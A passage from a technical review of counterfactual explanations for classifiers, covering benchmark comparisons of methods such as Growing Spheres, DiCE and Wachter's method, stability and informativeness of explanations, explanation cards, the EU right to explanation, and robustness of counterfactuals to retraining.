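A search method can also run quickly but need many queries. Growing Spheres was the fastest method in CARLA, at about a hundredth of a second per explanation, yet it can need tens of thousands of queries, as in the tests by Guerrero and Rojas. A short running time is therefore a poor guide to the cost when each prediction has to be paid for.

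Reported times may also leave out preparation. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* excludes the time its method takes to build a graph of how features are related. That is reasonable if the graph will be used for many explanations, but misleading for someone who needs only one.

Some papers combine all the measures into a single score, which depends on the weights. Guerrero and Rojas give queries a weight of 0.35 and validity 0.125. For one blood donor, MOC, a genetic algorithm, had the best combined score even though it failed in a third of its runs. Growing Spheres never failed and found enemies about 15 times closer to the donor, but it used more queries.

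### What the benchmarks found

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared 11 methods on three datasets, about income, credit and reoffending, using a logistic regression and a small neural network. No method was best at everything. For example, one method searches a local linear approximation of the neural network instead of the network itself. On the credit data it made no redundant changes, but it succeeded for only 7% of people.

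Growing Spheres succeeded every time on the income and credit data, but only 30% to 49% of the neighbours of the enemies it found were in the enemy's class, compared with 58% to 90% for DiCE, which looks for several diverse enemies. Growing Spheres also made 3.8 to 6.6 redundant changes per answer.

So many redundant changes are surprising, because the second stage of Growing Spheres is meant to remove them. CARLA's description mentions only the first stage, and Guerrero and Rojas's results with CARLA's version suggest that it never resets any features. If a search moves in a random direction through $d$ features, the l1 length of the change is about $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$ times its l2 length, which is 2.26 times for the 8 features of the diabetes data and 3.66 times for the 21 features of KC2, the software-fault data. The average changes that Growing Spheres made to one input from each dataset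 had the same ratios to two decimal places. Poor sparsity scores for Growing Spheres in studies that use CARLA are therefore probably due to the implementation, not the published algorithm.

Pascual-Triana, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic Counterfactuals (ONB-MACF)*, used CARLA to compare 11 methods on neural networks trained on eight datasets, with 200 inputs from each. They rescaled every measure so that 1 was best, then averaged them. Their own method had the highest average (0.868), followed by NICE (0.808), which copies features one at a time from a nearby real case of the other class, DiCE (0.752) and Growing Spheres (0.654). Growing Spheres scored 0.970 for respecting constraints but only 0.205 for the number of features changed.

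That average includes three measures of distance and two of sparsity. If each property counts once, DiCE ties with NICE and Growing Spheres is still fourth.

Growing Spheres does much worse when all the features are categorical. Guerrero and Rojas found that it succeeded in 11 of 100 runs for one tic-tac-toe position. For another, it never succeeded, even after a million queries per run.

*CEL* leaves out Growing Spheres but covers 14 other methods and 18 datasets. It also found no overall winner. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features. The method of Wachter and colleagues and CADEX, another gradient-based method, found close enemies, sometimes in regions with little data. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which use generative models, almost always succeeded and gave plausible answers. PPCEF probably has an advantage on plausibility, because CEL measures it with a normalizing flow, a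 neural network that estimates how common an input is, and PPCEF uses the same type of network to guide its search.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 27 methods on four datasets, with at most 50 refused people for each combination of method, model and dataset. These are some of their results on credit data with 20 features. PROBE and APAS look for answers that remain valid after small changes to the input or the model.

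| Method | Linear model: success | Linear model: distance | Neural network: success | Neural network: distance | Neural network: features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 1.50 | 100% | 1.80 | 4.2 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 100% | 0.13 | 70% | 0.17 | 7.9 |
| DiCE | 100% | 0.71 | 100% | 1.08 | 7.8 |
| PROBE | 100% | 0.20 | 50% | 0.14 | 9.0 |
| APAS | – | – | 100% | 0.16 | 6.0 |

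PROBE has the shortest average distance on the neural network, but it succeeded for only half the people. The averages evidently leave out the failures. On the reoffending data, PROBE succeeded for 34 of 50 people and changed 2.059 features on average. The total number of changes must be a whole number, and 2.059 gives one (70) when multiplied by 34 but not by 50. APAS's result is more impressive because it was almost as close and succeeded for everyone. Fifty people is also a small sample, so a method that succeeds for 25 of them could have a true success rate from about 36% to 64%.

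The linear model gives a fairer comparison between Growing Spheres and Wachter's method, because both succeeded for everyone. Growing Spheres returned enemies nearly 12 times as far away as Wachter's method did. Yes-or-no features may be part of the reason. CARLA's version of Growing Spheres sets them to 0 or 1 at random, and a single flip adds a full unit to the distance. If the version in RecourseBench does the same, its enemies will often be far away even when the boundary is close.

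A good result on one model or dataset may not carry over to another. On the reoffending data, LARR succeeded for everyone with a linear model but for nobody with a neural network. On a German credit dataset, it succeeded for everyone with a neural network too. But some trade-offs recur across studies. *PAR* (2026) reports that more plausible answers tend to be further away. The 2025 paper that leaves out preparation time found, on 140 datasets, that more diverse answers tend to be less plausible.

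### When the answer changes

A random search can return a different enemy each time it runs. When Guerrero and Rojas ran each method 100 times on the same diabetes patient, the standard deviation of the distance to the enemy was 16% of the average for Growing Spheres and 42% for their own method, ACE. For one blood donor, ACE's average distance was 78 with a standard deviation of 207, so a few runs ended very far away. Someone who ran ACE only once for that donor could get a poor explanation and not know it.

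Even when the distance is stable, the explanation may not be. Take the bank's small decision tree, which approves anyone with income above 1.5 or savings above 2.2. An applicant with income 1 and savings 1.7 can get approval by raising either by just over 0.5. A random search might recommend more income in one run and more savings in the next, always at the same distance. To detect this, one can run the search $R$ times and measure the average distance between the enemies:

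$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r < s} \|e^{(r)} - e^{(s)}\|$$

Ahmed and colleagues use the same formula to measure diversity, and treat a high value as good. That is right if the applicant sees all the options, but not if they see only one and it changes with each run. Averaging the enemies doesn't help either, because the point halfway between (1.5, 1.7) and (1, 2.2) is (1.25, 1.95), which the tree classifies as a refusal.

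Fixing the random seed makes a search repeatable but only hides this variation. Deterministic methods avoid it, and Pascual-Triana and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method over Growing Spheres. Even an exact, deterministic search can give very different answers to nearly identical people. To reach the tree's nearest approved input, an applicant with savings of 1.69 needs more income, while one with savings of 1.71 needs more savings. The two applicants are 0.02 apart, but their nearest enemies are about 0.71 apart, or 36 times as far. Under the bank's original formula and straight-line distance, by contrast, two applicants' nearest enemies are never further apart than the applicants themselves.

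Both answers from the tree are correct, so the instability comes from the model. A method that gave both applicants the same advice would be more stable, but it would tell one of them to make a slightly larger change than necessary. Laugel and colleagues cite criticism that some methods give explanations that change too much between similar inputs, while others give explanations so stable that they miss how the model behaves locally. A developer can also deliberately train a model so that these explanations mislead people about how it treats them.

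### Choosing a method and checking the answer

The choice depends first on what access the user has, then on the data and the purpose of the explanation.

| Access | Data | Purpose | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only, free | A few numerical features | Find the nearest boundary | Growing Spheres, run several times |
| Predictions only, costly, with some typical cases | Numerical or mixed | Find the nearest boundary | ACE |
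| Predictions only | Mixed | Get a rule that covers many inputs | LORE |
| Predictions and real cases | Numerical or mixed | Stay close to the data | NICE, or FACE if the route matters |
| Weights of a linear model | Numerical | Find the nearest enemy | The closed formula |
| Weights of a linear model | Features with limits or whole-number steps | Give advice, or prove that there is none | Ustun and colleagues' integer program |
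| Gradients | Numerical | Find one close enemy, or several | Wachter and colleagues' method, or DiCE |
| A complete tree ensemble | Numerical or mixed | Prove that no enemy is nearer | OCEAN or CPCF |
| A complete tree ensemble or small neural network | Numerical or mixed | Guarantee the class for many inputs | A conjunctive explanation |

Before anyone uses an explanation, its provider should make these checks:

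1. Submit the enemy to the original model exactly as the reader will see it. The bank approves (1.74, 1.74), but rounding to one decimal gives (1.7, 1.7), which scores 11.9.
2. Reset each changed feature in turn, and leave it reset if the class stays the same.
3. Check every change against the person's real limits, including how far each feature can move.
4. Run a random search several times. Keep the nearest enemy, and show the alternatives if the runs change different features.
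5. Repeat the search from slightly altered inputs to see whether a small error in the person's data would change the explanation.
6. If real cases are available, check how far the enemy is from the nearest one that the model classifies correctly, and whether the enemy is justified.
7. Record the cost function, the limits and the version of the model, so that someone else can repeat the search.

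## What a reader may conclude from one comparison

An explanation can pass every check in the last section and still mislead its reader. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if savings had been 2.25 instead of 1. The applicant might conclude that savings of 3 would also be enough, that income made no difference, or that a friend with a lower income would get the loan with savings of 2.25. Under the bank's formula, only the first conclusion is true, but the applicant can't tell that from the comparison alone.

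### What validity and proof establish

A valid enemy shows only that the current model puts that exact input in the other class. A proof that it is the nearest enemy also shows that the model puts every closer input in the same class as the original. If a solver has proved that (1.6, 1.8), at a straight-line distance of 1 from the applicant, is the nearest approved input, then the bank refuses everyone less than 1 away. The applicant can therefore rule out raising savings to 1.9 and leaving income alone, without submitting that input.

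| Conclusion | Valid enemy | Proven nearest enemy |
|---|---|---|
| This input gets the other class | yes | yes |
| No closer input does | no | yes |
| Every changed feature had to change | no | yes, with l1 or l2 distance |
| Any one of several changes would be enough alone | no | no |
| A larger change also works | no | no |
| The unchanged features don't matter | no | no |

The third row follows from Laugel's proof that resetting any changed feature of the nearest enemy to its original value gives an ally. If an enemy has not been proved to be the nearest, some of its changes may be unnecessary. For example, the bank would approve (2, 2.25), but it would also approve (1, 2.25), so the rise in income was not needed for approval.

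The last row is easy to overlook because the difference vector leaves out the unchanged features. At (1, 2.25), income still contributes 3 of the 12 points, and if it fell to 0.9 the bank would refuse the loan again. Wachter and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have happened if the listed variables had been different and all the others had stayed the same. If a bank doesn't mention that the other variables must stay the same, the reader may assume that only savings count.

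### When a larger change fails

Suppose the bank now uses this small decision tree:

| Savings | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| at most 2 | any | refuse |
| above 2 and up to 4 | at least 0.8 | approve |
| above 2 and up to 4 | below 0.8 | refuse |
| above 4 | any | refuse |

If savings move in steps of 0.01, the nearest approved input for the applicant at (1, 1) is (1, 2.01), and a solver can prove this. The bank tells the applicant to raise savings by 1.01. To be safe, the applicant saves until the balance reaches 4.5, and the bank refuses again.

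A training algorithm could produce the last row without anyone at the bank intending it, if the few past applicants with savings above 4 happened not to repay. The proof is still correct because it covers only inputs less than 1.01 away from the applicant.

### What the reader already knows about the model

How much a reader can infer from an enemy depends on what they already know about the model. Under the bank's original formula, the difference vector from (1, 1) to the nearest enemy is (0.6, 0.8). An applicant who knows that the boundary is a straight line can work out all of it from this one comparison, because the line must pass through (1.6, 1.8) at a right angle to that vector. The only such line is 3 × income + 4 × savings = 12. An applicant who doesn't know that the boundary is straight learns only that the bank refuses everyone within a distance of 1 of (1, 1).

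In 2025, Günther and colleagues gave this dependence a mathematical form. They start with the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all models that the reader considers possible. The prediction for $x$ rules some of them out, and the explanation may rule out more. An explanation is informative, in their sense, if it leaves a set with lower Rademacher complexity than the prediction did:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

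The $x_i$ are $n$ random inputs, and each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1, set by a coin toss. The complexity is high if the set nearly always contains a model whose scores match the coin tosses. If the explanation leaves the complexity as high as before, the model could still do almost anything at other inputs.

By this test, a merely valid enemy is uninformative if the model could be a tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function. Whatever classes the random inputs have, some tree can match them all and still give the enemy its class, because a tree can always have another leaf. The same argument applies to any fixed number of enemies, so showing ten is also uninformative.

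Limiting the tree's depth changes the result. A tree with at most $K$ levels of splits has at most $2^K$ leaves, so a tree with two levels has at most four. The original input occupies one leaf and the enemy must occupy another, which leaves two for all other inputs instead of three. Günther and colleagues prove that, under this depth limit, a valid enemy is informative whenever $n$ is at least $2^K - 1$.

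A reader who knows a valid enemy's score can also draw a conclusion about the inputs around it if the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For example, if the enemy's score is 0.2 above the threshold and $L$ is 0.5, every input less than 0.4 from the enemy must be in the same class as the enemy.

An enemy proven to be the nearest is informative even for the very large sets of models, because it rules out every model that changes its decision inside a ball around the original input. In their abstract, Günther and colleagues call counterfactual explanations in general uninformative for differentiable functions, but their proof covers only enemies that have not been proven nearest. Their claim that practical methods never guarantee the nearest enemy is also too strong, since solvers such as OCEAN find it for forests, up to a small numerical tolerance.

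The negative result is narrow. An applicant who can reach exactly (1, 2.25) has learned something useful, even if it reveals little about the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that one can't judge an explanation method from individual explanations alone. Their proofs also assume continuous features, for which the chance that another person has exactly the enemy's values is zero. If all the features are categories, many real people may share an enemy's values, and its class can then be informative under their definition.

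For advice, the result still matters, because hardly anyone who follows a recommendation ends up at exactly the recommended point.

### Stating how far an answer holds

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and is refused a loan. The bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan works only if a balance above $14,000 is also acceptable and being two years older doesn't change the decision. She may also assume that the same advice would work for people like her.

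They call these assumptions monotonicity, stability of the counterfactual and stability around the input. For a score $f$ and a threshold $t$, an enemy $e$ is stable if it lies inside a box in which the model approves everyone:

$$f(z) \ge t \quad \text{for all } z \text{ with } l < z < u, \qquad \text{where } l < e < u$$

The limits $l$ and $u$ are set separately for each feature and may be infinite. Stability around the input requires a similar box around the original input $x$. The model must refuse everyone in that box and approve each of them after the same change $e - x$.

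If the model could be any continuous function, an enemy is informative if and only if it comes with at least one of the two boxes. A guarantee that the bank would still approve after a further increase in one feature isn't enough alone, because it covers only a line, and random inputs almost never fall on a given line.

With a continuous model, any enemy that scores above the threshold has some box around it, but the box may be far too small to be useful. The reader therefore needs to know its size. Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides the explanation should calculate the size and state it in plain language on an "explanation card".

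The calculation is easy for a single decision tree because the enemy's leaf is already a box. Suppose the bank with the tree above advises the applicant to raise savings by 1.5, to 2.5. The bank could write on the card that this works as long as savings end up above 2 but no higher than 4 and income stays at 0.8 or more. To find who else could use the advice, the bank lowers the box's savings limits by 1.5 and keeps the part where it currently refuses people. The same increase would work for anyone with savings above 0.5 but no higher than 2, and an income of at least 0.8.

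One of the published cards explains a tree trained on German credit data. Its advice to an applicant is to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. The advice remains valid with higher savings, but only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition few people would guess. According to the card, a change in job or number of dependants could also change the decision.

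Another card shows that someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week would get a prediction of high income by obtaining a master's degree and working 32 hours. The guarantee covers longer hours but no degree above a master's, because the box covers only one leaf. The neighbouring leaf may well give the same prediction, so the tree could still predict a high income for someone with a doctorate.

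Finding a large box takes more work for a forest or a neural network, as does computing guarantees over sets of inputs, which Ignatiev and colleagues do with solvers. The cards also describe only one version of the model, so the bank would have to recalculate them after retraining.

### Several answers and what they reveal

Two enemies can be equally near and give the reader different impressions. With the tree from the last section, the applicant at (1, 1.7) could get approval by raising either income or savings by the same amount. An applicant who sees only the income change will think that income was too low, while one who sees only the savings change will blame savings. Both answers are correct, but neither gives the sole reason for the refusal.

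Ties also let the bank choose which enemy to show. If one of two equally near enemies differs from the applicant in race and the other differs in income, the bank can show the second and never mention the first. A tie-breaking rule set in advance would remove that choice, as would showing both.

The enemies in a diverse set are chosen to differ from one another, even if some are further from the input. The loan applicant's flipset, the list of alternative changes from an earlier section, is one example. The applicant could raise both features to reach (1.6, 1.8), raise savings alone to 2.25, or raise income alone to 2.67.

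Together these answers show that both features count and that either can be enough alone, which the nearest enemy alone doesn't show. They also let the applicant choose among them. Their average distance is 1.31 instead of 1, so they describe the area close to the applicant less precisely than three enemies near (1.6, 1.8) would. However, those three would be nearly identical to each other.

More answers take longer to read, and readers may combine them in ways that don't work. Under the bank's formula, the three inputs lie on the same straight boundary, so any mixture of them is also approved. The tree that approves high income or high savings can refuse a mixture, so the bank should say whether the options can be mixed.

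Someone still has to choose which answers to show. Wachter and colleagues suggest considering what the person can change, how likely a change is in the real world, and what ethics or law requires the organisation to disclose. These criteria can conflict. In the law-school example, no student could have changed their race, but ethics or law might still require showing an answer that involves race.

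### What people learned in an experiment

In *LEAFAGE*, Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2019) tested explanations that compare cases from both classes. They asked people to imagine buying a house with the help of an AI application that uses five features to predict whether a house's value is high or low. They recruited 114 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the responses of the 86 who passed the attention checks.

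Each participant saw 40 houses with the model's predictions. Some predictions came without an explanation, and others came with a chart of feature importance, tables of similar houses from both classes, or the chart and the tables together. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5. They then saw a similar house and said what the model would predict for it.

| Explanation | Understood the prediction (1–5) | Had enough information (1–5) | Felt more confident (1–5) | Average test score |
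|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.52 | 8.40 |
| Feature importance | 3.92 | 3.76 | 3.68 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 4.02 | 3.98 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 4.10 | 3.98 | 8.56 |

The test scores are probably out of 10, since 40 houses divided among four conditions gives 10 each. People felt that they understood more when they saw similar houses, and the difference from no explanation was statistically significant for all the ratings. They also predicted the model better, by 0.43 points, but that difference was not statistically significant. Showing feature importance lowered the score by 1.2 points compared with no explanation, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, although people rated it as helpful.

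Participants said the charts made it hard to work out what value of a feature would change the prediction. A counterfactual explanation gives that value, which is some reason to expect it to do better than feature importance. But the experiment is only indirect evidence, because the houses were real cases from the training data rather than computed enemies, and participants saw up to five houses from each class instead of a single comparison.

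The test may also have been too easy to show a benefit, as Adhikari and colleagues suspect. People scored 8.4 with no explanation, perhaps because they already knew that large houses tend to cost more. The new house also resembled the one they had just seen, so repeating the earlier prediction would often have been right. The statistical method may also have helped hide an effect, since it treats the conditions as separate groups of people, although each participant seems to have seen all four. Comparing each person's scores across conditions might have detected a smaller difference.

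Real cases are plausible because they actually occurred, but the experiment didn't compare them with the nearest computed enemies, so it can't show which help people more. A fairer test would give one group the nearest enemy and another group a more plausible one, then ask both about inputs other than the one explained. For the bank's tree with the upper limit on savings, participants could be asked to predict the decision at savings of 3 and of 4.5. They should also be able to answer "can't tell", since that is often the only justified conclusion from one comparison. Measuring only satisfaction would favor explanations that make people overconfident.

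Günther and colleagues leave testing their cards to future work, but they cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and co-authors as evidence that people find counterfactuals easier to understand when they cover a region instead of a single point.

### Understanding, contesting and altering a decision

Wachter and colleagues gave three purposes for explaining a decision to the person it affects: to help them understand it, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what they could change to get a different result in future. What the comparison must provide depends on the purpose.

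A valid enemy helps a person understand a decision by showing at least one way in which it depended on their data. It isn't enough on its own for a person who wants to change the decision. They also need to know how far the answer holds and whether the action would affect other features, which requires causal knowledge.

The comparison can help someone contesting a decision find a record worth checking. Wachter and colleagues point out that the GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data but, on their reading, doesn't require organisations to say which records most influenced a decision. Without that information, a person may have to check tens of thousands of items. If the nearest enemy changes only the savings balance, it is sensible to check that balance first, although an error in another record could also have caused the refusal.

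A comparison can also expose a dependence that the organisation has to justify, as the law-school counterfactuals did with race. Such a comparison can support a complaint of discrimination. But race may still have affected a loan decision even if it is absent from the applicant's difference vector, so a single counterfactual can't show that the model doesn't discriminate.

Whether the explanation helps also depends on how the complaint is reviewed. Wachter and colleagues describe four possible procedures. A person could decide the case from scratch, ignoring the model, or decide with the model's help. The model could also decide again, either with a person checking the data and the processing or with no human involvement. Evidence about the model would make no practical difference if the person ignored the model. It could matter under the other three procedures, for instance by revealing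 a wrong input.

### What European law requires

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. They read Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, as requiring only a general account of how the system works. They proposed that organisations should go beyond their legal duties and provide counterfactuals.

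The Court of Justice of the European Union went further than that reading in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, summarises the facts. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of her credit standing, which Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed automatically. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision came about, and that the explanation had to enable her to understand and challenge it.

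According to the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The press release adds that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result.

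This wording supports counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them. It also doesn't specify the nearest enemy or a particular distance. A counterfactual alone would probably be insufficient, because it lists only the features that change. An applicant who hears that savings of 2.25 would have been enough doesn't learn that the bank also used their income. A safer explanation would list all the personal data the model used, describe how they affected the decision, and then give the comparison.

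If an organisation objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must refer the matter to an authority or a court, which balances the interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to cause fewer such conflicts because they disclose little about the algorithm. That is plausible for a complex model, but for a linear model with two features, the exact nearest enemy can reveal the whole rule.

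In March 2026 the EU Court of Justice ruled that an organisation may refuse an access request as abusive if the person's only purpose is to seek compensation for an alleged breach, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access*.

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues explain that Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the person asks, the organisation must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, it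 can cover a decision that a human makes with the system's help.

Article 13 requires the developers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output. After an amendment in 2026, it applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into certain regulated products. Günther and colleagues think a developer could supply an explanation card to help meet Article 13, and the bank could then use the card to write the applicant's explanation under Article 86. This is their own legal analysis, and the European standards that will guide compliance are still in development.

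## Comparing the decisions of two models

The bank may have several models to choose from, and it may replace the current one before the applicant reapplies. Running the same search on two models shows whether an applicant would need to make the same changes under each. Even if two models are equally accurate, an applicant who makes the changes needed for approval under one may still be rejected under the other.

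### One applicant, two models

Suppose the bank's current model approves an application if 3 × income + 4 × savings is at least 12, as before, and a new model approves it if 4 × income + 3 × savings is at least 12. The applicant at (1, 1) scores 7 on both, so both models reject the application. The comparison takes four steps, all using straight-line distance as the cost function.

1. Find the nearest enemy under each model and compare the distances. The enemies are (1.6, 1.8) for the current model and (1.8, 1.6) for the new one, each at a distance of 1.
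2. Compare the difference vectors, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The current model requires a larger rise in savings, and the new one a larger rise in income.
3. Submit each enemy to the other model. Both score 11.8, so each model refuses the other's enemy.
4. Search for the nearest input on which the models disagree.

This applicant is equally far from approval under both models, but switching models can still change the decision. Someone who reached (1.6, 1.8) just before the switch would miss approval by 0.2 points under the new model. With l1 distance, the explanation for the current model is to raise only savings, by 1.25, while the explanation for the new model is to raise only income, by the same amount.

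In symbols, the fourth step is

$$\min_{z} \; c(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_1(z) \neq f_2(z)$$

Growing Spheres can run this search if it submits every point to both models and treats a disagreement as an enemy. When both models refuse $x$, they also refuse every point closer to $x$ than the nearer of their two enemies, so no disagreement can be closer than that enemy. The third step of the loan example therefore already found the nearest disagreement.

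The extra search matters when both models approve the nearer enemy. Suppose the new model instead copied the current one but refused anyone with savings above 4. Both would have the same nearest enemy, (1.6, 1.8), and the first three steps would show no difference. The fourth step would find a disagreement at (1, 4.01), just over 3 away.

### Equal accuracy, different distances

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, ran one standard search on many models to see whether the nearest input that is classified differently is equally close in equally accurate models. Each model had an encoder, trained beforehand on other data, that turns an image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a linear classifier head that assigns a class to the embedding. Gemou and colleagues trained only the heads.

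The search changes the embedding, not the image or text itself. It starts at the original embedding $z_0$ and repeatedly moves in the direction that raises the score $h_{y'}$ of the runner-up class:

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(z_t + \eta\, \nabla h_{y'}(z_t)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\Pi$ keeps the point within a fixed radius of $z_0$. The search stops when the class changes or the step limit is reached. All models for the same task had the same step size, radius and step limit.

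For each task, the table shows the two encoders with the closest accuracy. Success is the share of searches that changed the class. The last column shows how much success varied when Gemou and colleagues retrained each encoder's head.

| Task | Encoders | Accuracy gap (points) | Success gap (points) | Gap in average steps | Success range after retraining heads (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
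| Simple shapes | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 | 53 | 57 | 13, 11 |
| Handwritten digits | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 | 65 | 47 | 12, 22 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 | 27 | 29 | 22, 6 |
| Film reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0 | 19 | 44 | 33, 10 |
| Film posters and plots | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 2 | 15 | 6 | 17, 13 |

The gaps for shapes and digits are much larger than the variation from retraining, so they probably come from the encoders. For film reviews, retraining BERT's head alone changed success by more than the gap between BERT and RoBERTa, so that gap could come from the heads as easily as from the encoders.

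In 14 of the 23 combinations of task and encoder, accuracy varied by at most 1 percentage point across retrained heads, while success varied by between 6 and 34 points. The heads started from different random weights, but a regularised linear head has a single best solution, so much of this variation probably arose because training stopped before reaching it. Consistent with this, the heads that differed most from a support vector machine trained on the same embeddings tended to have less success and more distant enemies.

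Gemou and colleagues also measured the data support for each class change, using the distance from its endpoint to the 20th nearest training embedding of the target class. They separated supported changes, which ended near such embeddings, from those that ended in sparse regions. Models also differed in data support, and the chest X-ray models had more failed searches and fewer supported changes than the models for other tasks.

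Distance to the boundary predicted the search's success much better than accuracy did. This is unsurprising because a search of limited length succeeds mainly when the boundary is near. Adding data support improved the predictions further. The results cover only linear heads on fixed encoders, so they may not apply to networks trained end to end.

### Why equally accurate models conflict

Accuracy measures how often a model is right on real cases, which doesn't determine exactly where its boundary runs between those cases. If applicants were spread evenly over the square where income and savings each run from 0 to 5, the bank's two models would disagree about only 7% of them. Those applicants lie in two wedges between the boundaries. If half the people in each wedge would repay, both models make the same number of mistakes, so the bank can't use accuracy to choose between them.

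A nearest enemy lies on a decision boundary, which is also the edge of a wedge where the two models disagree. Enemies are therefore far more likely than ordinary applicants to fall inside a wedge. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that predictions from similarly accurate models vary most near decision boundaries, and that this disproportionately affects people from minority groups. The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. A random seed or a slightly different sample of past applicants may determine which of these models a bank ends up with.

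### How often an enemy survives retraining

If retraining is equally likely to move the boundary towards the applicant or away, an enemy exactly on the boundary has an even chance of keeping the favourable class, however small the movement. The best recent measurements come close to this. For *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and generated enemies for them with several methods. They made 200 altered versions of each network and checked whether each version still gave the enemies the favourable class. The eight kinds of alteration included new random starting weights, resampled training data, a different architecture and small random changes to the weights.

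Enemies from Wachter's method remained valid 52% to 68% of the time, depending on the dataset, but even the most disruptive alteration, resampling the training data, changed only 4.9% of ordinary test predictions. Almost half of a bank's old advice might therefore fail while 95% of its decisions stayed the same, and the bank could easily miss the failures.

Whether an enemy survives a change to the model depends heavily on the kind of change. On breast cancer data, enemies found by Wachter's method survived 96% of the time when the weights changed slightly, but only 50% when training started from new random weights. For APΔS, a method that guards against small changes in the weights, the figures were 94% and 11%. Its guarantee is correct but doesn't cover retraining. A survival rate therefore means little without a description of how the model changed.

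The next table averages survival over all eight kinds of alteration. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of the feature's median absolute deviation. HELOC is a credit dataset.

| Method | HELOC: survived | HELOC: distance | Breast cancer: survived | Breast cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52% | 0.44 | 68% | 1.16 |
| APΔS | 95% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.69 |
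| Nearest real case | 83% | 0.86 | 95% | 1.55 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.92 | 97% | 1.86 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.37 | 100% | 2.62 |

An enemy that stays valid when the model changes is usually further from the original input, but not always. On HELOC, APΔS found closer enemies than Wachter's method, and they stayed valid much more often. Greater distance doesn't guarantee validity either, since the nearest real case was almost as far away as BetaRCE's enemy but stayed valid less often.

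An earlier study, *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020), tested enemies from Growing Spheres on other models of similar accuracy. Enemies from a method that used a generative model to stay near real cases remained valid more often in almost every comparison, but they required larger changes. Besides resembling real people, plausible enemies therefore have the advantage that they tend to lie deeper in regions that similarly accurate models classify the same way.

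### Making an enemy last

The simplest protection is to go past the boundary. Lengthening the loan applicant's step by just over 4% leads to (1.63, 1.83), which both the current and the new model approve. But the bank usually doesn't know the new model in advance, so it has to guess how large a margin to leave.

The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) reports that a higher score is enough for some kinds of protection in linear models but may not be in more complex ones. A network can give a point a high score and its neighbours low ones, so a small shift of the boundary can still exclude that point. RobX therefore scores many random points around a candidate and moves the candidate towards a real approved case until those scores are high and similar enough. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, this kept at least 99.9% of enemies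 valid, but even the balanced setting gave enemies 1.7 to 3.0 times as far away as Wachter's.

A more systematic approach describes a set of plausible models and looks for the nearest point that all of them approve. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, do this for models whose training loss is close to the best achievable. They approximate the set of possible weights by an ellipsoid around the current weights $\hat\theta$. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives a point $e$ then has a formula, and the search requires it to reach the threshold $t$:

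$$\hat\theta \cdot e - \sqrt{2\varepsilon\, e^\top H^{-1} e} \;\ge\; t$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets how far a model's loss may exceed the minimum, and $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights change. The square root acts as a margin that is larger in directions where the data leave the weights uncertain.

If the set contains all weights within 0.2 of (3, 4), the margin is 0.2 times the length of $e$. The nearest point that all these models approve is about (1.66, 1.88), at distance 1.10 instead of 1. For neural networks, Turbal and colleagues vary only the last layer, so the guarantee doesn't cover retraining the whole network.

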